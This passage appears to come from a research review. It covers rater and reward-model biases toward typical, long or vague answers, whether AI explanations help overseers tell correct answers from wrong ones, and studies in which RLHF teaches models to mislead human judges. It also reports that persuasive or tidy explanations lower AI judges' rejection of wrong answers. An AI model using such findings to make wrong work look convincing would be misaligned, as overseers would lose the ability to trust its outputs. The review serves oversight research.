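In their main pairs, Zhang and colleagues found that raters tended to prefer the more typical of two answers with the same correctness rating. This does not show that raters choose typical falsehoods over atypical truths. The analysis of all 28,283 pairs estimates an average effect of typicality after adjusting for correctness, but gives no separate result for pairs in which the more typical answer was rated less correct.

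Even the tie-breaking result has several possible explanations. On a five-point scale, two answers that both score 4 can still differ in accuracy. If the more probable answer is usually slightly more accurate, some of what looks like typicality bias is a preference for accuracy.

The opposite error is also possible, because human raters also score correctness. A rater impressed by a familiar-sounding answer may score it too high on correctness as well as helpfulness. Some matched pairs would then pair a wrong typical answer with a correct atypical one, and matching them would hide part of the bias. Telling these possibilities apart would require checking the answers against the facts.

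Improbable text may also deserve its lower helpfulness rating, because it is often less clear or less relevant. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to create pairs of stories that were equally good but not equally predictable, and failed. When they made the model's choice of words more random, one story had a map showing a river that, according to the next line, had not existed for centuries. They rated eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six of them. Three of the less predictable stories had serious breaks in logic or coherence, compared with none of the more predictable ones. The sample is tiny, and four of the pairs were deliberately extreme.

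A text's probability under the base model is also only a rough measure of how typical a rater finds it, because the rater has read a much smaller and different selection of text than the model learned from. Probability per token can also vary with length, because the first few words of any text are hard to predict and make up more of a short one. When Nik Khah and Bahreini scored stories without including the prompt, a one-word story, "Silence", was about three times as surprising per token as an ordinary story. Zhang and colleagues included the prompt, but their regression had no term for length. If longer answers have more probable tokens and raters like longer answers, α will partly reflect the preference for length.

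*Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy and colleagues, 2026) sets typicality against correctness, though with pictures instead of text. One request is for an animal near a pond with exactly one small branch in the background. One picture shows a cockroach and a single branch. The other shows a cat, a much more typical animal, but gets the branch wrong. Six people judged 900 pairs like this, and the majority chose the correct picture in 91% of the pairs about animals, 86% of those about people and 82% of those about objects.

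So people mostly choose a correct but atypical answer over a typical one that is wrong when they can check by looking. The participants saw only pairs in which the typical picture was wrong, so their errors could have come from details that were hard to spot rather than from a preference for typical pictures. The developer with the holiday-pay program can't see at a glance whether it handles part-time employees correctly, so typicality may matter more in that case.

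Automatic scorers did much worse on the same pictures. Those trained on human preferences scored the correct picture higher in only 25% to 62% of pairs, and GPT-5 did so in 51% to 56%. Ties counted as errors, so results near 50% are hard to interpret. But one scorer, PickScore, was right only about a third of the time in every category, which suggests that it favoured the typical pictures.

### Features that look like quality

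Text probability depends on many features that a rater might notice, such as layout, length and vocabulary. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested such features one at a time in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add a feature, for example by making it longer, and then rewrite the result to remove it, so that GPT-4o had rewritten both of the versions they compared. For each feature, they compared the scores of four reward models with human judgments of 100 pairs. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers judged the pairs for vagueness themselves because the questions needed specialist knowledge.

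| Added feature | How often people preferred the version with it | How often reward models scored it higher |
|---|---|---|
| List formatting | About as often as the reward models | 89.5% |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Vagueness | Much less often than the reward models | About 61% |

People and reward models rated answers with lists similarly, but people rated answers with padding and jargon much lower than reward models did. A reward model's scores are therefore not an accurate record of what raters like.

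Where did the reward models get these preferences? Bharadwaj and colleagues looked at 2,500 pairs from the data that had trained them. When only one answer in a pair was a list, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. If the raters' choices were right, a list is evidence that an answer is the better of the two with a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, and jargon is evidence with a ratio of about 1.2. (Bharadwaj and colleagues describe these as human choices, but Zhang and colleagues class the dataset as a mixture of human and other labels.)

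Raters slightly favored jargon in the training data but disfavored it in the experiment. This may be because technical terms in ordinary answers often come from a person or model that knows the subject, while GPT-4o's rewriting added the terms without adding knowledge. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest another reason, that a feature is more noticeable when nothing else differs between the answers.

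A list, like comments in a program, can make an answer more helpful without making its claims more likely to be true. Length is some evidence of quality when the extra words cover more of the question, but not when they are padding. A preference for vague answers is harder to justify. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters penalise vague statements less because they are harder to prove false. For the same reason, a system that doesn't know the answer can easily produce them.

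Outside experiments like this, it is difficult to tell a bias from a reasonable preference. The French government runs a public site where people compare AI answers, and *compar:IA* (2026) notes that its voters may favour longer, more confident or more emoji-filled answers, which is hard to separate from what users genuinely want. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, found that length and three other simple features each had little effect alone in a set of human preferences collected by Anthropic, but improved predictions of people's choices when combined. This does not show whether the choices were good ones.

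In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) built a test from public votes in which people's preferences conflicted with superficial style. Five reward models agreed with the voters on only 20% to 51% of these pairs. This is further evidence that reward models can follow style where people do not. Because the cases were deliberately chosen to be difficult, the results do not show how often reward models go wrong overall.

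### Familiar model styles

Reward models may also respond to the style of particular language models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, compared the probability of each of 4,800 answers under one language model with its typical probability under nine others. This comparison largely removes general typicality and leaves what is distinctively typical of that one model.

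The scores of all five reward models tested correlated only weakly with this measure. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models, which corresponds to 4% to 16% of the variation in how answers ranked. Some correlations were positive and others negative, so a familiar style can lower a score as well as raise it.

A model's style probably carries some information. If one model usually gives better answers than another, recognising its style is a reason to expect a better answer. But this is evidence about the model's average quality, so it is almost no help to an overseer who already knows which system wrote the holiday-pay program and wants to know whether that program is correct.

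AI judges differ from people here too. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses an experiment in which five AI models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. The models had much the same preferences and did not detectably favour their own writing beyond that.

Whether preference training makes AI judges favour predictable text is less clear. Nik Khah and Bahreini used the models from their story experiment as judges and adjusted for length. When asked which of two stories was better, no trained judge favoured the more predictable one by even 1 percentage point more than its base model did. For the pairs that differed most, the data could not rule out a shift of about 5 points. The models in both families were small, so larger judges may behave differently.

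### Corrections that move the bias

Features like length are only partly informative, so developers have tried to remove their influence on reward models, but this can overcorrect. Fein and colleagues gave reward models school maths problems with correct and incorrect answers, and varied the length of the correct ones. An older reward model favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, penalised long answers, and some therefore scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

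Correcting one feature can also make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a reward model and subtracted a penalty for length from the reward. Increasing the penalty shortened the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty left both where they had started, so the penalty caused the change.

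Lamparth and colleagues conclude that training pressure moved from length to confidence. Reward models tend to score confident answers higher. Fein and colleagues found that starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" lowered reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. But expressions of doubt also add words, so a length penalty would discourage them even if the reward model did not score confident answers higher. Lamparth and colleagues' experiment does not separate these explanations.

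Without the penalty, stated confidence was useful evidence. A randomly chosen correct answer came with higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 72% of the time, where chance would give 50%. With the largest penalty, this fell to 65%. The penalty was meant to stop the model from exploiting length, a weak sign of quality, but it made stated confidence, a better sign, less informative.

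The way developers test a correction can hide such problems. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published method that adjusts reward scores for length. Across all answers to a set of general requests, the method cut the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same request, however, the four modern reward models then favoured shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before the adjustment. Training compares answers to the same request, so the correlation among those answers matters more.

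Correcting a reward model for several features at once may work better than correcting for one. Liu, Miao and colleagues' method raised reward models' agreement with voters on the style-conflict test by an average of 18 percentage points when it adjusted several features, compared with 15.7 when it adjusted one. But Lamparth and colleagues found that none of 30 published works on such corrections reported enough to show that they had removed a bias rather than shifted it to other features. Showing this would require training a model with the corrected reward, or at least using the reward to select among a model's answers, and then measuring the features that the correction did not target.

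## Whether AI explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones

A preference between two answers does not show which answers someone would accept. Raters could prefer the more familiar-looking of two correct programs and still reject every wrong one. The developer with the holiday-pay program has to accept or reject it. An explanation helps if it leads the developer to accept more correct programs, or fewer wrong ones, without adding as many mistakes of the other kind. If the developer accepts more of both, the explanation may only be reassuring. To tell the difference, researchers have to record how often people accept correct and wrong answers separately.

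### Discriminability and the decision criterion

Signal detection theory separates the two effects. Psychologists and engineers developed it in the 1950s for tasks such as spotting aircraft on a noisy radar screen, and *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies it to people who take advice from an AI system. The hit rate is the share of correct answers that the overseer accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers accepted.

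The theory assumes that each answer gives the overseer some impression of how right it is, and that the overseer accepts every answer whose impression clears a certain bar. The impressions of correct answers form one bell curve and those of wrong answers form another. Discriminability, written d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) measures in standard deviations. The decision criterion, c, is the position of the bar relative to the midpoint between the curves. If both curves have the same width, then:

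d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. An overseer with a d' of 0 accepts correct and wrong answers equally often. A negative c means the overseer leans towards accepting.

Suppose the developer reviews 100 correct programs and 100 wrong ones without explanations, and accepts 70 of the correct ones and 40 of the wrong ones. Then d' is 0.524 − (−0.253) = 0.78, and c is −½ × (0.524 − 0.253) = −0.14. The table uses invented figures to compare this case with two kinds of explanation.

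| | Accepts if correct | Accepts if wrong | d' | c | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.14 | 65% |
| Tidy explanation | 84% | 58% | 0.79 | −0.60 | 63% |
| Explanation with a figure the developer can check | 80% | 26% | 1.48 | −0.10 | 77% |

The tidy explanations make every program look better, so the developer accepts 18 more wrong programs and is no better at telling wrong programs from correct ones. The checkable figures nearly double d', the measure of how well the developer tells them apart.

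Overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. It barely changes when the tidy explanations are added, because the extra correct programs the developer accepts nearly make up for the extra wrong ones. If 95% of the system's programs are correct, tidy explanations even raise the developer's accuracy from 70% to 82%, but only because the developer accepts more programs and most of them are correct. *Beyond AI advice* similarly finds that taking more advice improves performance when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can hurt it when the AI is less accurate.

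A change in c does not show why people accept more. If tidiness makes every program look better by the same amount, the figures are the same as if the developer had become more lenient. d' depends on the reader as well as the explanation, so if it fails to rise, the explanation may have contained no diagnostic information, or the reader may have missed what was there.

The theory also assumes that an influence such as a changed base rate moves the criterion (c) but not discriminability (d'). *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this on AI models that had to identify AI-written texts. Telling them that 80% of the texts were AI-written, instead of 20%, changed c by an average of 1.19. It also changed d' by an average of 0.14, but in no consistent direction, so a change in d' of that size is weak evidence of a real difference in discriminability.

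### Experiments with people

Research on older AI systems suggested that explanations may not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. In a small 2019 study of a nutrition recommender, Eiband and colleagues found that people trusted it about as much when its explanations contained no information as when they were real. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues reported that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

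In a more recent experiment, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from an AI system called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong, but nobody told the participants this. Some answers came with an explanation from ChatGPT, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

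The researchers got the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, whether or not it was. This put ChatGPT in much the same position as the consultant in the debate experiments, who has to argue for an assigned answer. The values of d' and c in the table follow from the percentages.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with correct answers | Agreed with wrong answers | d' | c |
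|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

Discriminability is negative in the first row because the researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong. People were more likely to agree with Theta when it made the mistake they would have made.

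Explanations clearly made people more willing to agree, lowering c by about 0.25 with or without sources. With explanations, d' rose by 0.17 when there were no sources and fell by 0.05 when there were. The rise is about one standard error if we treat the answers as independent, so it could easily be chance.

Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each response justified its answer. Responses with explanations but no sources scored 5.52 when the answer was correct and 5.51 when it was wrong. How well a response seemed to justify its answer was therefore no evidence that the answer was right, at least for these questions.

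People also reacted when a response lacked its usual parts. In their comments, 28 participants said they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation, and 29 said they had done so when it gave no sources. Theta's correct and wrong answers lacked these parts equally often, so their absence had a likelihood ratio of 1. Outside the experiment, a missing source might well be a sign that an answer is wrong.

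Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. When there was no explanation, they raised d' by 0.49, about three standard errors, and barely changed c. The links led to real and mostly accurate pages, so participants could look the answer up, but 189 of the 308 never clicked on one. When people clicked, they agreed with 82% of correct answers and 63% of wrong ones, for a d' of 0.57. When they had links but ignored them, they agreed with 75% of correct answers and 76% of wrong ones, for a d' of about 0. People chose whether to click, so some of this difference may come from who clicked and on which questions.

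### When the evidence is one click away

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people checked eight claims with the help of an AI system that judged each claim true or false and stated how certain it was. The study made the evidence easier to reach by letting participants open the two documents behind each judgment without leaving the page. Participants then chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. One group read an explanation of the verdict, a second read why the system was more or less certain, and a third got no real explanation.

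| Explanation | Used the prediction when correct | Used it when wrong | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 | −0.12 |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 | −0.22 |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 | −0.05 |

Discriminability was nearly the same in all three groups. The criterion moved slightly towards acceptance with explanations of the verdict, but the groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the prediction. So explanations did not noticeably mislead people here, but they did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones either.

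Warren and colleagues credit the documents for this. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot show how people would have done without the documents, because everyone had them. People also seem to have used explanations as a substitute for reading. In the group without explanations, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups.

People have good reason to trust a system's stated certainty, but here it did not help them tell right predictions from wrong ones. Participants used 63% of the predictions made with high certainty and 47% of those made with low certainty, but the researchers had chosen the eight claims so that the system was right equally often at both levels. The explanations of uncertainty therefore had little chance to help, because they explained a number unrelated to whether the prediction was correct.

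The researchers had removed the names of the sources from the documents, and some participants also tried to guess how reliable a document was from its format, its language and especially its use of statistics. One said that actual numbers from respectable sources would usually be enough to decide the question, although the documents didn't show whether their sources were respectable.

### Explanations that did help

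The best argument for explanations is that a wrong answer can be hard to defend without saying something false or contradictory. Kim and colleagues found contradictions in 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers and in none of the 12 for correct ones. One explanation included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about 50%.

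A contradiction like this is highly diagnostic, and some people noticed. Participants agreed with 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83% of those whose explanations were consistent. But 70% is still high for answers refuted by their own explanations, and it is close to the 73% agreement with wrong answers that had no explanation. The contradictions therefore did little more than cancel the reassurance that an explanation provided. They also arose by accident and affected only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways.

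Another approach is to reword an explanation so that it gives readers information they otherwise lack. A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, and these give some indication of whether its answer is right, but users normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to read a model's explanation and estimate the chance that its answer was correct. With ordinary explanations, people overestimated the models' accuracy, and their estimates separated correct answers from wrong ones less well than the models' own probabilities did.

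The researchers then had the models write nine versions of each explanation, one for each combination of three lengths and three degrees of expressed confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Length is only one feature that could make an explanation look typical of good ones, but this result shows that it can reassure people without being diagnostic.

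When Steyvers and colleagues selected the version of each explanation whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. This works only if the system expresses doubt mainly when it is likely to be wrong, and an overseer who reads a single explanation cannot know whether the system does this.

### Understanding how the system reached its answer

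An explanation can also be unfaithful, meaning it misrepresents how the system reached its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes faithfulness from utility, which is whether an explanation helps people achieve a goal, such as deciding more accurately, so a rise in d' is one kind of utility.

An explanation can be useful even if it is not faithful to how the system reached its answer. Theta, the system in Kim and colleagues' experiment, was fictional, and ChatGPT wrote its explanations on request. They therefore did not report how Theta had reached its answers, but the contradiction about Brazil was still good evidence that the answer was wrong. Even a perfectly faithful explanation would be little help to a reader who could not tell that its reasoning was bad.

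Faithfulness matters more when the overseer wants to know what the system was doing. But even if the model does use the steps it writes down, people may misunderstand how it uses them. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested this in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, using chains of thought that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written while solving simple maths problems.

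The researchers deleted one sentence from a chain of thought, kept everything else the same, and had the model write a later sentence again. If the new version meant something different, the later sentence depended on the deleted one. They turned the results into 50 multiple-choice questions. For each question, participants saw a later sentence and four earlier ones, and picked the one whose removal would change the later sentence. They also saw the start of the changed sentence as a hint.

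The 80 participants all had at least a bachelor's degree. They chose the right sentence 29% of the time on average, when guessing would give 25%, and nobody reached 50%. Taking longer did not help, and neither did a scientific background or experience with AI. On 25 of the questions, at least half the participants chose the same sentence, but this popular choice was right only 40% of the time. (The abstract gives 42%, but 10 questions out of 25 is 40%, and no whole number of questions would give 42%.)

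One example concerns a man called James who runs 60-metre sprints. The model's later sentence stating that each sprint is 60 metres depended on an earlier remark, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that remark, the model began to work out something else first. Most readers would probably expect the later sentence to depend on an earlier one that gives the same distance.

The result is striking, but the test is narrow. The distance also appears in the problem itself, so the model can restate it even if someone deletes the sentence that mentions it. Deletion therefore misses a sentence's influence when the model can get the same information elsewhere. It also counts a change in the order of the working as much as a change in the calculation, and the models solved all of these problems correctly. People's accuracy varied a lot between the models, from 38% for DeepSeek-R1 to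 21% for Qwen3-32B, which is below chance. People may have looked for sentences with relevant content, as they would in a person's reasoning, while Qwen3-32B's next sentence more often depended on a passing remark.

Levy and colleagues did not measure typicality or diagnosticity. Their participants never had to decide whether an answer was correct, and a reader who misunderstands how the model used its sentences can still check the arithmetic in them. The result is more worrying for an overseer who reads a chain of thought to learn why the system did something, for example to find out whether it took the part-time rule from the company's policy document.

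### AI judges of answers about images

AI models often judge answers themselves, and the most detailed test of explanations so far used them instead of people. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, had 14 AI models judge answers to questions about charts, medical scans and other pictures. The judges saw the picture, the question and a proposed answer, and rated the answer as definitely correct, probably correct, probably incorrect or definitely incorrect. Of the 180 answers, 84 were correct and 96 were wrong.

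The judges saw the same answers with several kinds of accompanying text. A plain explanation gave ordinary reasons for the answer in 80 to 100 words. A chain of thought was the reasoning the model wrote along with its answer. Persuasive explanations used one of 41 techniques, such as flattery, threats or appeals to experts. The two controls were an empty explanation that would fit any picture and a chain of thought about a different question. The table shows averages across the 14 judges.

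| Accompanying text | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Change in c | Change in d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 57.6% | | |
| Plain explanation | 87.4% | 70.3% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Chain of thought | 88.3% | 71.4% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Persuasive explanation | 87.4% | 70.1% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Empty explanation | 74.9% | 54.5% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Reasoning about another question | 46.0% | 25.5% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

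This closely matches the pattern for tidy explanations in the invented example. With explanations, the judges rejected about 29% of the wrong answers, down from 42% without them, and they also rejected fewer correct answers. Their average discriminability did not clearly change. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed most of the problem.

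When the judges had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", a plausible explanation led them to accept it 36% to 39% of the time. With an empty explanation, they accepted it 10% of the time, which gives some idea of how often they change their minds for no good reason.

### Is it the form or the content?

These judges paid attention to whether an explanation supported the particular answer in front of them, and its form alone did not persuade them. The empty text began "After carefully examining the image and considering all relevant factors" and never mentioned anything specific. It made the judges slightly less willing to accept answers. Reasoning about another question made them much less willing, although it had the right style and vocabulary.

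This counts against the idea that anything shaped like an explanation is enough, and it differs from what Eiband and colleagues found with people. It is weaker evidence against an effect of typicality, because the empty texts were not typical good explanations. Four people rated a sample of the texts from 1 to 5 for how well they read as reasoning for the answer. Chains of thought and persuasive explanations averaged about 4.5, and the empty texts averaged about 2.

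Specific, coherent support for the answer is itself typical of good explanations. Language models can write it for wrong answers too, and the judges' d' did not clearly rise, which suggests that they gained little from reading it. A better test of typicality would hold the support constant and vary how conventional the explanation looks.

The persuasive techniques come fairly close to such a test, and on average they had no more effect than plain explanations. Three AI models rated how much persuasive rhetoric each technique added, but the ratings did not correlate with how many more wrong answers the judges accepted. Threats were among the most effective techniques, but lowered rejection of wrong answers by only 14 to 15 percentage points, compared with about 13 for plain explanations.

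In a smaller experiment, 12 of the judges assessed answers to questions about objects in everyday scenes. They rejected 73% of wrong answers shown without explanations and 58% of those shown with plain ones. When the researchers also drew a red box around the object named in each answer, the judges rejected 50% of the wrong answers. A box makes an answer look carefully checked, but the researchers drew one for right and wrong answers alike.

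Explanations may have helped the judges in this experiment tell right answers from wrong ones slightly better. The average rates imply a d' of about 1.7 without explanations and 1.9 with plain explanations. Accuracy still fell from 80% to 77% because the judges became much more willing to accept answers.

### How far the result reaches

Judges varied widely around this average. The eight open models, which were mostly small, rejected about 20 percentage points fewer wrong answers when they saw explanations. Four of the six commercial models rejected between 4 and 13 points fewer, and the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more. Luna improved most clearly, and its discriminability rose by 0.50 with plain explanations. But it also rose by 0.29 with the empty text, so a good part of the improvement did not depend on what the explanations said.

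Cai and colleagues used commercial judges that are no longer the strongest models, and set them to the lowest level of reasoning available. A judge that reasons for longer might be less affected, although the effect persisted when six of the open models thought step by step before giving a verdict. The effect was larger when the researchers merged the answer and explanation into a single response, which is how most people receive answers from AI systems.

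Knowing the subject gives judges some protection against persuasive explanations of wrong answers. On 70 easy questions, the judges gave the right answer 93% of the time when they had to answer for themselves. They rejected 84% of wrong answers without explanations and 77% with persuasive ones. This drop is about half the size of the one on the main set, but it means a judge can know the right answer and still accept a defence of a wrong one.

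The AI judges may not be a good model of human overseers, even though explanations also lowered the criterion for people in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Those people could check Theta's answers only when links came with them, and most never clicked on one, whereas the AI judges always had the relevant picture. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, where people did have the relevant documents, explanations had no clear effect. People who have the evidence may therefore be harder to sway than these AI judges, but nobody has given both the same task.

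### Warning the judge

The obvious remedy is to tell judges to be careful. Cai and colleagues tried this by adding one sentence to the instructions of ten of the judges, all of which read persuasive explanations. The table gives the average results.

| Added instruction | Rejected wrong answers | Rejected correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% |
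| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% |
| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% |
| Work out your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |
| Be conservative about accepting | 30.4% | 14.3% |
| (No explanation and no added instruction) | 40.2% | 22.5% |

Warnings about the explanation had almost no effect. The instruction to be conservative worked best, but no instruction restored the average rejection of wrong answers to its level without explanations.

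Gemma 3-12B responded most to the instruction to be conservative. The share of wrong answers it rejected rose from 26% to 49%, but the share of correct answers it rejected also rose, from 10% to 25%. Its d', the signal detection measure of how well a judge distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones, stayed at 0.64. The instruction made the judge stricter with every answer, which is worthwhile if wrong answers are common or have serious consequences, but no better at telling which answers were wrong.

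The average rates imply a d' of about 0.5 whether or not judges are told to work out their own answer first. Doing so ought to help, because it gives them something to compare the proposed answer with. But the judges may not have followed the instruction properly, since they had to output only a verdict and had little or no room to reason. On the harder questions, their own answers are also often wrong, which makes the comparison a weak test.

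## What happens when models are trained on approved explanations

The explanations in these experiments came from models that had already finished training. When developers train a model on raters' approval, as in RLHF, the raters also influence what later explanations look like. There is an argument that this gradually makes a good-looking explanation worthless as evidence:

1. Raters approve explanations partly for features that usually accompany correct answers.
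2. Training on this approval makes those features more frequent.
3. The model can produce the features as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one.
4. The features therefore stop distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, while raters who still rely on them approve more answers than before.

Any of the first three steps could be false. The slight preference for typical text in existing ratings gives some support to the first. Kim and colleagues' experiment supports the third, since people thought ChatGPT's explanations justified wrong answers as well as correct ones.

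*The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) tests the second step by looking inside a small model, Gemma 2 2B, as it learned from the UltraFeedback ratings. The researchers described what it learned using features that people can interpret. Training relied more on features of presentation than on concepts such as honesty, and it made the model's text less coherent. GPT-4 supplied the ratings, so this is evidence about training on an AI judge's approval.

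### A worked example

Suppose that explanations of holiday-pay programs sometimes cite a clause of the company's policy for each rule. Before training, 80% of explanations of correct programs do this, and 40% of explanations of wrong ones. Raters like the citations, so after training nearly all explanations include them. The share of programs that are correct is 50% both before and after training. All these figures are invented. The last three rows describe a judge who accepts a program whenever its explanation has the citations.

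| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, if the program is correct | 80% | 98% |
| Citations, if the program is wrong | 40% | 95% |
| Likelihood ratio of the citations | 2 | 1.03 |
| Probability that a program with citations is correct | 67% | 51% |
| Programs accepted | 60% | 96.5% |
| Discriminability (d') | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Right decisions | 70% | 51.5% |

Approval rises from 60% to 96.5% although the programs are no better, so a developer who tracks only approval will think the training was very successful. The d' of 0.4 overstates the judge's ability. An explanation either has citations or doesn't, so the judge cannot set a stricter standard and is right barely more often than chance.

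A judge who noticed the change could stop relying on citations, but would then have almost no evidence of whether a program was correct. Missing citations would still lower the probability of a correct program to 29%, but only 7 explanations in 200 would lack them.

The likelihood ratio therefore has to be measured on the trained model's own explanations. A developer who measured it before training would still think that citations made a program 67% likely to be correct. Similarly, Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can show whether a correction to a reward model removed a bias or moved it to another feature, even to someone who knows the true quality of every answer.

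Training may also make the programs better. If it raised the share of correct programs from 50% to 80%, a program with citations would be about 80% likely to be correct, and the developer would be better off. But the citations would still be nearly useless for identifying the incorrect programs.

### Features that a wrong answer cannot easily have

The argument fails if a feature is difficult or impossible to produce for a wrong answer. In the earlier example, 60% of explanations of correct programs and 5% of explanations of wrong ones reported a figure for one unusual employee's pay that matched the developer's own. Suppose raters check these figures and approve only the explanations that match. A correct program can always supply a matching figure, so training might raise the 60% to 95%. A wrong program can supply one only for an employee it happens to get right, so the 5% might rise to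 just 10%.

The likelihood ratio of a matching figure falls from 12 to 9.5, but d' rises from 1.9 to 2.9 because a missing figure has become much more informative. A missing figure used to cut the odds that the program was correct by a factor of 2.4, and now it cuts them by a factor of 18.

All of this depends on the raters doing the sum. If they approve any explanation that mentions an employee's pay, the model will learn to include a pay figure, and a made-up figure is no harder to produce than a real one. How hard a feature is to fake therefore depends on how carefully raters check it.

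### Text selected to seem human

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, studied what happens when someone fits text to the cues people rely on. Across six experiments, 4,600 people judged whether a person or an AI system had written self-descriptions like those in job applications, dating profiles and holiday host profiles. The experiments therefore test the argument's conclusion for judgments of authorship, not correctness. In the three main experiments, participants were right 50% to 52% of the time.

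People judging whether a human or an AI wrote a text agreed with one another more than chance would predict, because they shared mistaken ideas. They took first-person speech and mentions of family as signs of a human author, but these were about as common in the AI-written texts. They took bad grammar as a sign of AI, but it was more common in the human texts. Nonsense and repetition were better cues. When a different group of people marked texts for these, a simple rule based on their answers identified whether the author was a human or an AI 58.8% of the time.

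The researchers then trained classifiers to predict which texts people would think were human-written, and used them to select AI-written texts. New participants judged 65.7% of the selected texts to be human-written, compared with 51.7% of texts that people had written and 51.6% of ordinary AI-written ones. Between human-written texts and the selected ones, a judgment of "human" therefore had a likelihood ratio of 0.79 in favour of a human author. Starting from even odds, a text judged to be human-written had only a 44% chance of being so.

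The classifiers acted much like a reward model, except that they selected finished texts instead of training the model that wrote them. They did not need to be very accurate, since those from the main experiments predicted people's judgments correctly only about 58% of the time. People's impressions were already useless before the selection, so the experiment shows that selection can make useless evidence misleading, but not that it can make good evidence worse.

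Feedback may not teach overseers better cues. In the job-application experiment, participants who were told immediately after each judgment whether they had been right were still only 51.2% accurate.

### Whether RLHF made wrong answers more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used human judges to test the argument's conclusion as it applies to correctness. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The 35 judges had access to the story but only three minutes to judge the answer. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run it and write their own tests.

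The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because the students mostly wrote a few simple tests themselves. Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The table gives the judges' decisions.

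| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Judges' errors, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

In the first row, the judges did worse than a coin toss after training. Their approval of wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points, but their total approval rose by only 6, so they probably accepted fewer correct answers than before. This suggests that they did not simply become more lenient, which would have raised approval of correct answers too. The comparison is rough because the figures for wrong answers cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

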